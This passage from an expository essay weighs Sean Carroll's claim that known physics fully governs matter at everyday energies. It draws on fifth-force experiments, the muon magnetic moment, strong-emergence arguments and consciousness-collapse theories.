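Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the new force relative to gravity, and $\lambda$ is its range, beyond which it fades rapidly. The lighter the particle that carries the force, the longer the range. A range of 100 micrometres corresponds to a particle mass of about 0.002 electron volts.

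The torsion balance, which Henry Cavendish used to measure gravity in 1798, is still the best instrument for forces that act over the width of a cell or more. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) describes the latest version from the University of Washington. A platinum disk hangs from a wire above a second platinum disk. Both disks have patterns that repeat 18 and 120 times around the circle. As the lower disk turns, any attraction between the patterns twists the wire in a regular rhythm. A gold-coated metal membrane ten micrometres thick between the disks blocks electric forces. The researchers brought the disks to within 52 micrometres of each other and found no departure from Newton's law of gravity.

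Carroll took his limits from a compilation published in 2009. Any fifth force had to be weaker than gravity at ranges above 100 micrometres, and less than a thousandth as strong at a millimetre or more. According to Murata and colleagues, a group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China has since lowered the limit at centimetre ranges to below one ten-thousandth of gravity's strength. The Washington experiment has since excluded forces about as strong as gravity down to ranges of tens of micrometres, roughly the width of a large cell.

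Gravity between cells is extraordinarily weak. Take two cells of $10^{-12}$ kilograms each, 100 micrometres apart:

$$F=\frac{Gm^2}{r^2}=\frac{6.7\times10^{-11}\times(10^{-12})^2}{(10^{-4})^2}\approx7\times10^{-27}\ \text{newtons}$$

The molecular motors that carry cargo inside a cell pull with a few piconewtons. One piconewton ($10^{-12}$ newtons) is about $10^{14}$ times larger than the gravitational attraction between the cells. If only the drag of water opposed this attraction, each cell would move about the width of an atom in 80 years. A fifth force weaker than gravity would move them even less.

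The limits are looser at shorter ranges, partly because small objects exert small forces and partly because stray electric effects are harder to remove. At one micrometre, the limits Carroll compiled allowed a force up to $10^9$ times stronger than gravity. With a force that strong, two specks of cell material, each weighing $10^{-15}$ kilograms, would attract each other across a micrometre with about $7\times10^{-20}$ newtons, which is about 15 million times less than a piconewton.

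Different experiments give the strongest laboratory limits at different ranges. The table follows Murata and colleagues, with brain structures added for comparison.

| Range of the force | Most sensitive test | Comparable size in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 metre | Geology and astronomy | Larger than a brain |
| 1 millimetre to 1 metre | Torsion balance | Brain regions |
| 1 micrometre to 1 millimetre | Torsion balance | Cell bodies |
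| 10 nanometres to 1 micrometre | Casimir experiments | Synapses |
| 10 picometres to 10 nanometres | Neutron scattering | Atoms, ion channels and membranes |
| Under 10 picometres | Large Hadron Collider | Smaller than any atom |

In the Casimir effect, two surfaces very close together attract each other because of quantum fluctuations in the electromagnetic field. No shield can block this attraction, so Ricardo Decca's group found a way to cancel it. They placed a gold-coated sphere over a disk with sections of gold and silicon, all under the same thin layer of gold. The Casimir force depends almost entirely on the surface, so it is the same over every section. A force that depends on mass would be stronger over the gold, which is much denser than silicon. The group's 2016 limit on such a force at about 100 nanometres was a thousand times stricter than their previous one.

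At the scale of atoms, physicists use neutrons because they have no charge, so electric forces barely affect them. *Constraining Yukawa-type interaction and coupling constant of axionlike particles to nucleons* (2025) derives new limits from the attraction between atoms and a surface. These are the strongest Casimir-type limits between one and two nanometres, but neutron scattering gives stronger ones. *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling* (2025) uses the cooling of neutron stars to limit such forces, because a new light particle could carry heat out of the star. Murata and colleagues leave this astronomical approach out of their comparison.

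Other physicists study atoms in which a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, takes an electron's place and orbits much closer to the nucleus. *Probing Short-Distance Modifications of Gravity via Spin-Independent and Spin-Dependent Effects* (2025) uses these atoms to set limits on forces with ranges of about $10^{-13}$ metres, a thousandth of the width of an atom. *Constraints on Yukawa-type New Forces from the Lamb Shift in Muonic Hydrogen* (2026) reports that the energy shifts new forces could produce are much too small for present instruments to detect.

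The loosest limit that matters to chemistry is at the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, where Carroll's figures allow a new force up to a millionth as strong as electromagnetism. A millionth of the energy that binds hydrogen's electron is about $10^{-5}$ electron volts, some two thousand times less than the energy of random thermal motion at body temperature, which is about 0.03 electron volts per particle. Such a force would also act in every atom, in rocks as well as brains, so chemists' measurements of bond energies would already include its effects.

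Some tests might miss a fifth force that acts on only some kinds of matter. There are few possibilities to check, because ordinary matter consists of electrons, protons and neutrons. Physicists can look for such a force by comparing objects of different chemical composition, which contain these particles in different proportions. Murata's group at Rikkyo University did this in 2017 at distances of about a millimetre.

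Many of the researchers who ran these experiments hoped to find extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity stronger at short distances, and a positive result would have made them famous. None of the experiments was designed to look for minds. If a force acts between ordinary particles wherever they are and is strong enough to move an ion in a neuron, the probability *d* that these searches would have detected it is very close to one.

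### The anomalies that remain

Physicists have results that the Core Theory may not explain. For two decades the best known concerned the muon, which behaves like a small magnet. The number $g$ measures the magnet's strength for a given spin. In the simplest theory $g$ is exactly 2, but the muon's brief interactions with other particles raise it slightly. Every kind of particle in nature contributes to the excess, including any undiscovered ones, so physicists compare the measured value of $a_\mu=(g-2)/2$ with the value they calculate from the known particles.

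An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York disagreed with the calculation, eventually by about 3.5 standard deviations. Fermilab, near Chicago, repeated it with a better apparatus, and the team announced its last result in June 2025 in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, give the combined value from both laboratories alongside the revised prediction that theorists published in 2025:

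| | $a_\mu$ | Uncertainty in the last digits |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.001165920715 | 145 |
| Predicted | 0.00116592033 | 62 |

The measured and predicted values of the muon's magnetic moment now differ by only 0.6 of their combined uncertainty. This is because the prediction changed, while the measurement has hardly moved since the Brookhaven experiment. The hardest part of the calculation is the contribution of quarks and other particles that are affected by the strong force. In 2020, theorists estimated it from data on collisions between electrons and positrons. In 2025, they used supercomputer calculations from first principles, partly because a newer collision experiment, CMD-3, had disagreed with the older ones. Predictions based on collision data still conflict with the one from first principles, and Aguillard and colleagues write that a firm comparison with theory must wait until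 physicists resolve that conflict.

Suppose an unknown particle caused the whole remaining difference between the muon's measured and predicted magnetism. A muon decays in about two millionths of a second and plays no part in chemistry, so the unknown particle would have to affect electrons to matter there. In most theories, its effect on magnetism is proportional to the square of the affected particle's mass, which makes the effect about 43,000 times smaller for an electron than for a muon. The electron's magnetism would change by about one part in $10^{14}$. Even if the difference were ten times larger, no chemist could detect its effect on a reaction.

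Other puzzles are just as remote from chemistry. Two ways of measuring a free neutron's lifetime disagree by about nine seconds in fifteen minutes, but brains contain neutrons only inside nuclei. In 2022 one experiment found that the W boson, a carrier of the weak nuclear force, was heavier than predicted, though a later measurement agreed with the prediction. Neutrinos have mass, which the original Standard Model did not include, but they pass through people with almost no effect.

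The claim most relevant to ordinary matter comes from a Hungarian group, which in 2016 reported signs of an unknown particle that decays into an electron and a positron. Other experiments have not confirmed it. The particle's mass would be 17 million electron volts, so any force it carried would have a range of about $10^{-14}$ metres, a ten-thousandth of an atom's width. Such a force might matter in nuclear physics, but it could not reach from one atom to the next.

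### Unfinished physics and a finished regime

Carroll expects physicists to find new particles and forces, and he suspects that a deeper theory will replace quantum field theory, so he doesn't think physics is nearly complete. But he claims that none of these discoveries will change the predictions for chemical reactions. Similarly, general relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity without changing how engineers should build bridges.

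The history of technology supports Carroll's view that no undiscovered physics affects matter at everyday energies. He suggests that the last discovery in fundamental physics with a practical use was arguably the pion, a short-lived particle found in 1947. Since then, engineers have relied on increasingly clever arrangements of the same few particles and forces. The particles physicists have found more recently either decay almost instantly or interact too weakly to be useful. If undiscovered physics had such effects, someone would probably have used them by now, or at least have had to correct for them.

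One reader of Carroll's blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* pointed out that a physicist who discovers a new particle may drink a beer to celebrate, so unknown physics does affect everyday behaviour. Another reader replied that the particle affects the physicist only through known physics. It disturbs a detector, the detector changes a screen, and light from the screen enters the physicist's eye. Carroll rules out a direct influence on the atoms in the physicist's brain but allows indirect influences like this one.

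A reader raised a more serious objection. If physicists had never discovered quantum mechanics, they could have studied photosynthesis, found it complicated, and assumed that the chemistry they already knew would explain it one day. The reader concluded that until someone can derive biology from physics, nobody can be sure that physics isn't missing something. This is a fair warning against relying on biologists' failure to notice anything odd. But physicists discovered quantum mechanics by studying simple systems, such as hot ovens and hydrogen gas, where the older laws failed badly. If the Core Theory failed in a similarly general way at the energies of chemistry, we should see it in simple systems too.

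That reply does not cover a failure that occurs only in complicated systems. Carroll's list of loopholes in his own argument includes a law that depends on how particles are arranged and a mind that influences the outcomes of quantum measurements. As an example of the first, he describes a force that electrons, protons and neutrons would produce when arranged as a human brain but not when arranged as a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated that possibility carefully.

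## Whether laws tested on a few particles hold inside a brain

Collider and fifth-force experiments would not detect a force that particles exert only when they form a brain, because neither examines a brain. Carroll concedes that existing data do not necessarily rule out laws that take effect only in large, complex collections of particles. The switch in Carroll and Parola's equation would produce such a law.

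The chance of detection, *d*, is zero in a collider for a law of this kind, so the failure of colliders to find one does not change the probability that it exists. Carroll instead argues in his replies that such a law was improbable from the start.

### Locality and density

His main reply is that quantum field theory is local. Under local laws, the way matter is organised can affect each part, but only through what reaches that part. In an iron magnet, for example, the atoms' spins line up across the whole block, though each atom interacts mainly with its neighbours.

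Some small things respond to the wider organisation around them. In quorum sensing, for example, many bacteria release a signalling chemical, and each cell changes which genes it uses once enough of the chemical has built up. Carroll points out that this works because a bacterium has internal parts that can measure and record its surroundings. An electron has no internal parts that could do this.

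Suppose a new law changed the force on an electron at the back of the head whenever neurons at the front fired in a certain pattern. Light takes about half a nanosecond to cross a head, and relativity forbids the effect from arriving sooner. If it arrived later, something would have to carry it across the brain, and the theory would have to specify what.

Carroll's other reply is that a brain is nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. His unit of length is the electron's Compton wavelength, about $2\times10^{-10}$ centimetres, roughly the distance at which an electron stops behaving like a simple particle. A brain of 1,260 cubic centimetres contains about $10^{32}$ cubes of that width but only about $10^{27}$ particles, or fewer than one for every 100,000 cubes. Particle physics gives no reason to expect the laws to fail at such low density.

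This is a good answer to someone who thinks crowding makes the laws fail. But strong emergentists usually care about organisation, which differs between a brain and a cantaloupe even though their densities are similar. Measuring distances in Compton wavelengths also makes the particles seem more isolated than they are. An electron in an atom is spread over dozens of Compton wavelengths, so electrons in neighbouring atoms overlap, and in some solids they behave collectively.

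Measurements on such solids are better evidence. In a strong magnetic field and at low temperature, a thin sheet of billions of interacting electrons can have a resistance of exactly $h/e^2$ (about 25,813 ohms) divided by a whole number, where $h$ is Planck's constant and $e$ is the electron's charge. Physicists found the same value in gallium arsenide and in graphene, a form of carbon, to about one part in ten billion. If an electron's charge depended on how many others surrounded it, or on the structure of the material, the two values should have differed. Any new effect that appears in brains must therefore depend on something more specific than large numbers of particles or collective behaviour.

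### What a rival theory must specify

Carroll sketches how an organisation-dependent law might look. The rates of chemical reactions depend on the masses and charges of particles, so he lets these vary with the situation $S$:

$$m \to m(S), \qquad q \to q(S)$$

The theory must then define $S$ and explain how it changes over time. One candidate for $S$ is the quantity that Giulio Tononi's Integrated Information Theory identifies with consciousness, a measure of how far a system's parts work as a unified whole. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has calculated that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would score higher than a human brain. A theory that used this quantity would therefore predict that electrons behave strangely in such a grid, and physicists could test that prediction without a brain.

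The theory must also account for energy. A brain contains about $4\times10^{26}$ electrons. Suppose that waking up made each of them heavier by one part in a million. By $E=mc^2$, that would take about half an electron volt per electron, or 35 million joules in all. This is roughly 8,400 kilocalories, more than the resting man in Atwater and Rosa's chamber gave off as heat in three days. The body would have to absorb that energy at every waking and release it at every return to sleep. Yet the change would alter the energy that binds hydrogen's electron by only one part in a million, which random thermal motion would swamp, so it would be too small to affect anyone's thoughts. Carroll asks whether a "mental sector" might supply and store the missing energy, but such a sector would need laws of its own.

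Charge is even harder to vary. If the electrons in a brain changed their charge by one part in a billion and the protons did not, the brain would acquire a net charge of about 0.07 coulombs and a voltage of about nine billion volts, so the two kinds of charge would have to change together. Even then, the equations of electromagnetism have no consistent solution if charge appears or disappears at a point. In 1982 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a consistent theory in which a new field sets the size of all charges, so that they vary together. The field obeys a local equation and exerts a force between ordinary objects, so fifth-force experiments can search for it.

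Carroll and Parola add that a complete theory must avoid runaway instabilities, in which a system releases energy without limit. None of these requirements rules out an organisation-dependent law, but they make building a complete theory around one much harder than adding one to the equations.

Hospital scanners already provide a rough test of whether protons behave the same way in a brain as elsewhere. In magnetic resonance imaging, the protons in the head's hydrogen atoms absorb and emit radio waves at a frequency that depends on the protons' magnetism, and hence on their charge and mass. The scanner uses small differences in frequency to locate the source of each signal. If the charge-to-mass ratio of protons in an awake brain differed by ten parts in a million from that of protons in the scalp, a typical image would show the brain several pixels out of place, and radiologists would have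 noticed. This rules out a change that large throughout the brain's protons, but not one confined to a few ion channels.

### Is locality evidence or the point at issue?

A strong emergentist can object that Carroll's main reply begs the question, because it assumes that locality holds inside a brain. Anyone who believes that a brain's organisation directly affects its electrons already denies this. Carroll grants that his case for the Core Theory assumes a wholly physical world.

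The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder met the same complaint after arguing in *What is emergence?* (2020), a post on her blog Backreaction, that strong emergence conflicts with the Standard Model and that nobody knows of an example. A reader replied that physicists have no accepted theory of high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Hossenfelder answered that the Standard Model is a theory of them, though nobody can do the calculation. When the reader asked how she knew, she said that superconductors consist of particles and the Standard Model is the theory of those particles.

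That answer is circular as a proof, because the reader was asking whether a theory of particles holds for every collection of them, but it is a reasonable prediction from experience. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered ordinary superconductivity in 1911, and physicists could not explain it until 1957, when they did so using electrons, vibrating atoms and ordinary electric forces. Physicists have also tested local laws in magnets, lasers and stars, and they did not adopt those laws to exclude minds. As with the conservation of energy, success in other systems is evidence about brains but not proof.

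Carroll also has a theoretical reason to expect local field theories, since almost any deeper theory should look like one at low energies. A related explanation is in some doubt. The Standard Model is renormalizable, which means that its predictions depend on a limited number of measured constants, but most possible field theories are not. The accepted explanation is that the complications become negligible at larger scales. Ruetsche argues in *A Problem of Scale* that an essential part of this explanation may be inadequate. If she is right, physicists understand less well than they thought why their theory has such a simple form, but the experimental evidence for the theory is as strong as before.

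Carroll needs to assume that the world is wholly physical to conclude that the laws that hold in a brain are completely known. But he can argue without that assumption that a law tied to brains would be unlike anything physicists have found in other matter, so the assumption weakens his argument less than it may seem to.

### Does strong emergence have to modify physics?

The philosopher Philip Goff denies that strong emergence requires a change to the Core Theory. Goff defends panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter, and he debated Carroll in 2021. *Do electrons behave differently when they're in brains?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) recounts that Goff said the Core Theory's success did not count against panpsychism, and that Carroll told him bluntly he was wrong.

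In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff takes the Core Theory to be complete "on its own terms", as an account of the causal powers that particles and fields have by themselves. On his view, a conscious brain may have further powers of its own, and the two sets of powers together determine what happens. He thinks new neurobiological principles would operate in a brain without quantum field theory breaking down, so neurobiology is the place to look for them.

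A magnet lifting a nail illustrates his idea. The nail rises although gravity pulls it down, and nobody concludes that the law of gravity is false. The law describes one contribution to the motion, and magnetism adds another. If the Core Theory were similar, a mind could add a contribution without contradicting the theory.

But the Core Theory takes the complete state of the fields at one moment and gives their state at the next, so it is not a law for one force among others. Goff accepts that a superintelligence that knew everything about the particles in his brain, but relied only on the Core Theory, would wrongly predict where some of them would be. By the usual standard in physics, a theory that gives false predictions about a system is false of that system. Carroll therefore insists in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* that a theory of consciousness either leaves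 the Core Theory's dynamics intact or violates them.

Much of this dispute is about what to call the new powers. The two men agree that strong emergence would change how particles in a brain move, which makes it dynamical. Their substantive disagreement is about evidence. Goff thinks it is an open question whether brains contain such powers. He once accepted Papineau's argument that scientists would have found them by now, but conversations with neuroscientists changed his mind. He says neuroscientists know the basic chemistry of nerve cells and the broad functions of brain regions, but very little about how the cells produce those functions. One pixel of a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons.

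This fairly describes the human brain, where nobody has made the decisive measurements. Goff also mentioned that researchers had not finished mapping the brain of a maggot. They have since mapped the whole brain of an adult fly, and models built from the map predict some of its behaviour without new causal principles. This is only modest evidence against his suggestion, because a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

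If Goff's proposal is true, it could help neuroscientists resolve their long disagreement about whether consciousness depends mainly on the front or the back of the brain. If functions that electrochemistry could not account for turned up only at the front, that would be strong evidence that consciousness is located there.

### A patchwork of laws

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright questions an assumption Goff and Carroll share, that the laws of physics apply everywhere unless something adds to them. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she argues that nature may follow a patchwork of laws, each of which holds only in certain arrangements. Physicists get their most precise results from apparatus that shields a few causes from disturbance. In her view, those results support the laws in such arrangements and similar ones, but not throughout nature.

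Cartwright's example, borrowed from the philosopher Otto Neurath, is a banknote blown across a city square. Nobody can use mechanics to predict where it will land. A believer in universal laws says the wind exerts a definite force on the note at each moment, so Newton's laws determine its path. Cartwright replies that this is an article of faith unless someone can produce a model of that force.

In 2004 Umberto Pesavento and Jane Wang solved the equations of fluid motion for a falling sheet and reproduced the way paper flutters and tumbles. The path of a banknote blown around a square is still unpredictable, because tiny differences in the wind soon lead to large differences in the path. But it would be unpredictable even if Newton's laws governed the banknote perfectly, so the failure to predict it is not evidence against those laws.

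Cartwright's view would make it less surprising if a brain departed from the Core Theory, but it is not evidence that one does. It also leaves a coincidence to explain, since scanners and electrodes designed using physics tested outside the body work in living heads.

Ney (2020), in *The Fundamentality of Physics*, takes a position between the view that physical laws are universal and the view that they form a patchwork. Although she is a physicalist, she thinks physicalists are not justified in claiming that physics is or will be complete. She proposes that physics is only "maximal", meaning that its explanations cover more phenomena, trace them to deeper constituents and are more precise than those of any other science. Maximality would justify looking for a physical explanation of consciousness, but not certainty that an electron in a brain obeys the Core Theory, so it cannot replace completeness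 in the argument against dynamical emergence.

### A break between small and large scales

In *The Case for Strong Emergence* (Hossenfelder 2019), Hossenfelder looked for a gap in the argument against strong emergence. The essay concerns the mathematics that connects physics at different scales. Two years later, she dismissed strong emergence.

The strength of a force depends on the distance at which one measures it. For electromagnetism, it is about 1/128 at the tiny distances that physicists explore with Z bosons and about 1/137 at the size of an atom. Physicists describe such changes with an equation of the form

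$$\frac{dg}{dt}=\beta(g)$$

Here $g$ is the strength of the force, $t$ is the logarithm of the distance, and $\beta$ is a function calculated from the theory. Normally, the value of $g$ at one scale fixes its value at every other scale. Large-scale laws then follow from small-scale ones, so emergence in physics is usually weak.

Hossenfelder suggested that the chain of values might contain a singularity, a point beyond which the mathematics does not continue. Small scales could then fail to determine large ones, as in the made-up equation $dg/dt=\sqrt g$. In one solution, $g$ is zero at every scale. In others, $g$ is zero up to some scale $t_0$, which can have any value, and equals $(t-t_0)^2/4$ after that. All these solutions agree at the smallest scales, so someone who knew everything about those scales could not work out whether the force exists at larger ones.

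The strong nuclear force looks a little like this. 4 gravitons' *QCD and Reductionism* (2019), a physicist's blog post, notes that the force between quarks shrinks to zero at the smallest scale and appears only as one zooms out. But it reaches zero only in the limit of zero distance, and its strength at any greater distance fixes its strength at all others. Physicists have used this connection to calculate the proton's mass from the theory of quarks to within a few per cent.

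One objection to Hossenfelder's loophole is that the break might be in the theory's description of nature rather than in nature itself. In a forum thread about the essay, a reader named Heinrich suggested that a different but physically equivalent theory might provide the missing connection. Hossenfelder's notes mention a possible example, a method that translates intractable equations for certain materials into easier ones about gravity.

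A more basic objection is that the loophole concerns scale, not organisation. If the chain broke at the size of a cell, it would also break for cell-sized grains of sand, and physicists would find the new behaviour in simple materials. To affect only brains, the break would have to depend on how matter is arranged, which would again require the non-local switch. Why Evolution Is True's *Sabine Hossenfelder attempts to find real free will* (2018) describes the proposal as unconvincing and adds that Hossenfelder did not seem convinced either.

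The philosopher Emily Adlam gives a different reason to doubt that small-scale facts always determine large-scale ones. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, she argues that the equations connecting scales can be run in both directions, except at special values where interaction strengths stop changing, so large-scale facts could determine small-scale ones just as well as the reverse. She does not claim to have shown that reductionism fails, only that quantum field theory does not require it. Her claim is about physical size, and she says explicitly that it does not imply that mental events are irreducible to physical ones. It also does not imply that particles in a brain depart from the known equations, since she takes those equations as her starting point.

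### A limit on the precision of laws

The physicist Paul Davies proposed a loophole based on computation. He began with Rolf Landauer's idea that it makes no sense to treat a law as more precise than any calculation the universe could carry out. Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang.

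Some small systems need more than that. Describing a particle with two possible states takes two amplitudes. If $n$ such particles are entangled, so that they have a joint state but no separate states, describing them can take $2^n$ amplitudes, which passes $10^{120}$ when $n$ is about 400. Davies concluded that the basic laws might not fully determine what larger systems of this kind do, in which case new principles of organisation could influence them without contradicting those laws.

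The argument assumes that nature has to calculate what it does. Most physicists think that people calculate to predict a system, and that the system itself has no need to. Even if Davies is right about the limit, it would also apply to a drop of warm water, which contains vastly more than 400 interacting particles, so the principles would not be special to brains or even to living things. The proposal also leaves room for a mind to influence outcomes that physical laws don't determine, but a mind that raises an arm must push ions in a particular direction, and the proposal gives no rule for how it would do so.

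Davies pointed out that quantum computers could test his idea. If a machine with well over 400 fully entangled components behaved just as quantum mechanics predicts, his limit would be wrong.

Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes, in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, also appeal to the limits of computation. The halting problem is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and no single program can solve it in every case. They cite a newer theorem under which one could verify answers to the problem but would have no plausible way to derive them from the bottom up. They list six conditions that would together suffice for strong emergence, argue that five hold, and defend the sixth by analogy.

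Players of Conway's Game of Life have built working computers out of gliders and other patterns, so the halting problem applies to the game. No general method can determine, for every pattern, whether it will ever die out. Yet every cell follows the game's rule at every step. Similarly, being unable to derive a brain's behavior from physical laws would not mean that its particles broke those laws, so it would not help a mind to move matter.

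### The shapes of molecules

Chemistry may offer a case of strong emergence. The philosopher Robin Hendry argues that quantum mechanics does not explain the shapes of molecules, because chemists assume those shapes in their calculations rather than derive them.

The full quantum description of an isolated molecule starts from its total energy:

$$H=-\sum_A\frac{\hbar^2}{2M_A}\nabla_A^2-\sum_i\frac{\hbar^2}{2m}\nabla_i^2+\sum_{\text{pairs}}\frac{q_aq_b}{4\pi\epsilon_0r_{ab}}$$

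The first sum is the kinetic energy of the nuclei, the second is the kinetic energy of the electrons, and the third is the electric energy of every pair of particles. The formula does not specify which atoms are joined to which. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature, both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, so the formula is the same for both. The formula is also the same in every direction in space, so the lowest-energy state of an isolated molecule is perfectly symmetrical and has no definite shape.

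Chemists get round this by treating the nuclei, which are thousands of times heavier than electrons, as if they sat still. They choose positions for the nuclei, solve the equations for the electrons alone, and repeat the calculation for other positions. The energy has a low point at the shape of ethanol and another at the shape of dimethyl ether. Physics predicts which shapes are stable, and a sample's history determines which of them it has. But the assumption that the nuclei have definite positions doesn't come from the full equation. Hendry takes this to support the view that a molecule's structure governs its parts rather than just resulting from what they do.

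Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert reply that the difficulty is not special to chemistry. The symmetrical state is a superposition, a quantum combination of many arrangements of the nuclei. Explaining why chemists find only one arrangement is the same as explaining why the pointer on a measuring instrument shows one reading when the quantum state contains several, which physicists call the measurement problem. They argue that any solution for pointers will also work for molecules, without a special law of molecular structure.

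The behavior of ammonia supports their reply. The ammonia molecule is a pyramid, with its nitrogen atom on one side or the other of the plane of its three hydrogens. Its lowest-energy state is an equal combination of these two arrangements, and the next state up combines them with opposite signs. Microwaves of about 24 billion cycles per second move the molecule between these states, so the combinations have measurable effects. When chemists replace the hydrogen with deuterium, which is twice as heavy, the frequency falls to about 1.6 billion. Quantum mechanics predicts this fall, because heavier nuclei pass less easily from one arrangement to the other. Much larger molecules can take so long to switch that they keep one shape for as long as anyone observes them.

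Even if Hendry is right that nobody has derived molecular shape from the full Schrödinger equation, this does not show that an electron in a molecule moves differently than quantum mechanics predicts. Calculations that start from fixed nuclei agree closely with measured bond energies and frequencies, using only electric forces. If Franklin and Seifert are right, the missing explanation is the same one physicists already lack whenever a quantum system yields a single outcome.

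## Whether a mind could influence quantum measurement outcomes

Quantum mechanics seems to leave room for a mind to influence events because it gives only probabilities for most of them. If a radioactive atom has a 50 per cent chance of decaying in the next minute, nothing in the theory determines whether it will. A mind that made the atom decay on one occasion would not contradict any of the theory's predictions. Perhaps a mind could raise an arm in the same way, by choosing which ions cross a membrane.

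To be useful, a mind's influence on quantum outcomes would have to follow what the person wants. Suppose the quantum state gives a synapse a 50 per cent chance of releasing neurotransmitter on every occasion, and the synapse does release it half the time, but always when the person intends to move the left hand and never otherwise. The overall frequency would match the prediction, but the releases would correlate with the person's intentions in a way the quantum state does not account for, so completeness in its probabilistic form would be false.

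Carroll writes down how a mind might change the Born rule:

$$p(a)=|\psi_a|^2\quad\longrightarrow\quad p(a)=f(\psi_a,M_a)$$

Here $\psi_a$ is the amplitude for outcome $a$, and $M_a$ is some mental aspect of the situation. Carroll leaves the function $f$ open, but a simple choice is to multiply each ordinary probability by $e^{M_a}$ and rescale so that the total is one. If two outcomes are equally likely, and $M$ is 0.04 for the outcome the person wants and zero for the other, the wanted outcome happens 51 per cent of the time. For a rock, $M$ is zero and the Born rule holds, so experiments without conscious participants would never reveal the change.

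Carroll calls such a rule a "wild modification of conventional physics" and denies that it is a loophole. Its defenders would have to say what $M$ is, how it changes over time and exactly what $f$ is. He also sees no special advantage in changing the rule for outcomes, because altering the deterministic part of the theory could equally well let mental properties change the rates of chemical reactions.

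### Minds that trigger collapse

Some physicists and philosophers give the mind a role in measurement without changing the Born rule. Textbook quantum mechanics has one rule for undisturbed systems and another for measurements, but it does not define a measurement. In 1961 Wigner suggested that the measurement rule applies when a conscious being observes the system. He imagined a friend who looks at a system in a superposition of two states. If the Schrödinger equation applied to the friend too, the friend would end up in a superposition of two experiences. Wigner thought this absurd and concluded that a conscious being must obey different equations.

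Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, try to turn the suggestion that consciousness collapses the wave function into a definite theory. Suppose an electron is in a superposition of two places. A detector that registers it enters a superposition of two readings. When someone looks at the detector, the superposition spreads to the eye, then to the early visual areas of the brain, and eventually to whatever brain states correspond to conscious experience. In their theory, these states resist superposition, so the whole chain, from electron to brain, then collapses together with the usual probabilities.

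The simplest version of this theory forbids superpositions of conscious states, and it fails because of the quantum Zeno effect. A quantum system changes from one definite state to another by passing through superpositions of the two, beginning with a tiny admixture of the new state. If a law removes each superposition as soon as it starts to form, the system almost certainly returns to its old state every time, and it never changes. Chalmers and McQueen point out that nobody could then wake up from a nap. Consciousness also could not have arisen in a universe that began without it.

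Their answer is to allow superpositions of conscious states but make them unstable. They borrow the mathematics from a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, in which superpositions of different arrangements of mass gradually collapse on their own. In units where Planck's constant drops out, the general equation is

$$d\psi=\Big[-iH\,dt+\sqrt{\lambda}\,\big(A-\langle A\rangle\big)\,dW-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(A-\langle A\rangle\big)^2dt\Big]\psi$$

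The first term is ordinary Schrödinger evolution. $A$ is the property that resists superposition, $\langle A\rangle$ is its average in the current state, $dW$ is a small random fluctuation, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of collapse. When $A$ has a definite value, $A-\langle A\rangle$ is zero, so only ordinary evolution remains. Otherwise, the fluctuations raise and lower the weights of the alternatives until one has all the weight.

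Pearle compares collapse to a game between two gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin. The first gambler wins all the money 60 per cent of the time. In the same way, an alternative with a squared amplitude of 0.6 is the outcome of 60 per cent of collapses, as the Born rule requires. With a suitable $\lambda$, a conscious state can change before collapse reverses the change, yet no large superposition lasts long.

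For $A$, Chalmers and McQueen use the mathematical structure that Tononi's Integrated Information Theory assigns to each experience. Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, had developed the idea that the *amount* of integrated information triggers collapse. Chalmers and McQueen object that a person may have the same amount when seeing a green screen as when seeing a blue one, in which case a superposition of the two experiences would never collapse. The structure does differ between the two. Their version still requires people to be in small, brief superpositions of experiences. They admit that this is a significant drawback and that they don't know what such a state would be like.

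This theory changes a physical prediction, because two branches of a superposition can interfere, as light does after passing through two slits, and collapse destroys that interference. Physicists have observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, so anything that collapses quickly must be more complicated than those molecules, or at least different from them. Chalmers and McQueen suggest testing a pair of units in a quantum computer that keep swapping their states. By the standards of Integrated Information Theory, even this pair is slightly conscious. If it stayed in a superposition of two differently structured states, the simplest fast-collapse version of their theory would be false. They expect this result, and note that the theory could be revised to require a minimum amount of integrated information. The decisive experiment, which may never be feasible, would put an isolated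 human in a superposition of experiences and look for interference.

If consciousness causes collapse, whether the completeness of physics fails depends on what consciousness is. If it is a complicated physical property, collapse has a physical cause, though the law governing it would depend on how the physical system is organised. If consciousness is non-physical, the immediate cause of each collapse is non-physical, and Papineau's completeness principle is false.

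Chalmers and McQueen's theory that consciousness collapses the wave function does little for someone who wants minds to guide behaviour. Collapse would select one of the actions available to a person, with the same probabilities as if an unconscious property had caused the collapse. A physiologist who counted neural spikes or ion channel openings would therefore find nothing unusual. Chalmers and McQueen accept that creatures without consciousness could have behaved in the same way, and that the mind's role amounts to rolling dice.

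Several interpretations of quantum mechanics need no observer. In the many-worlds interpretation, collapse never happens, and each outcome occurs in its own branch of reality. In pilot-wave theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them. In spontaneous-collapse theories such as Pearle's, a physical process produces the outcome whether or not anyone looks. Chalmers and McQueen reply that the existence of rivals is no reason to reject an interpretation. That is fair, but given these rivals, the measurement problem is not evidence that minds influence outcomes.

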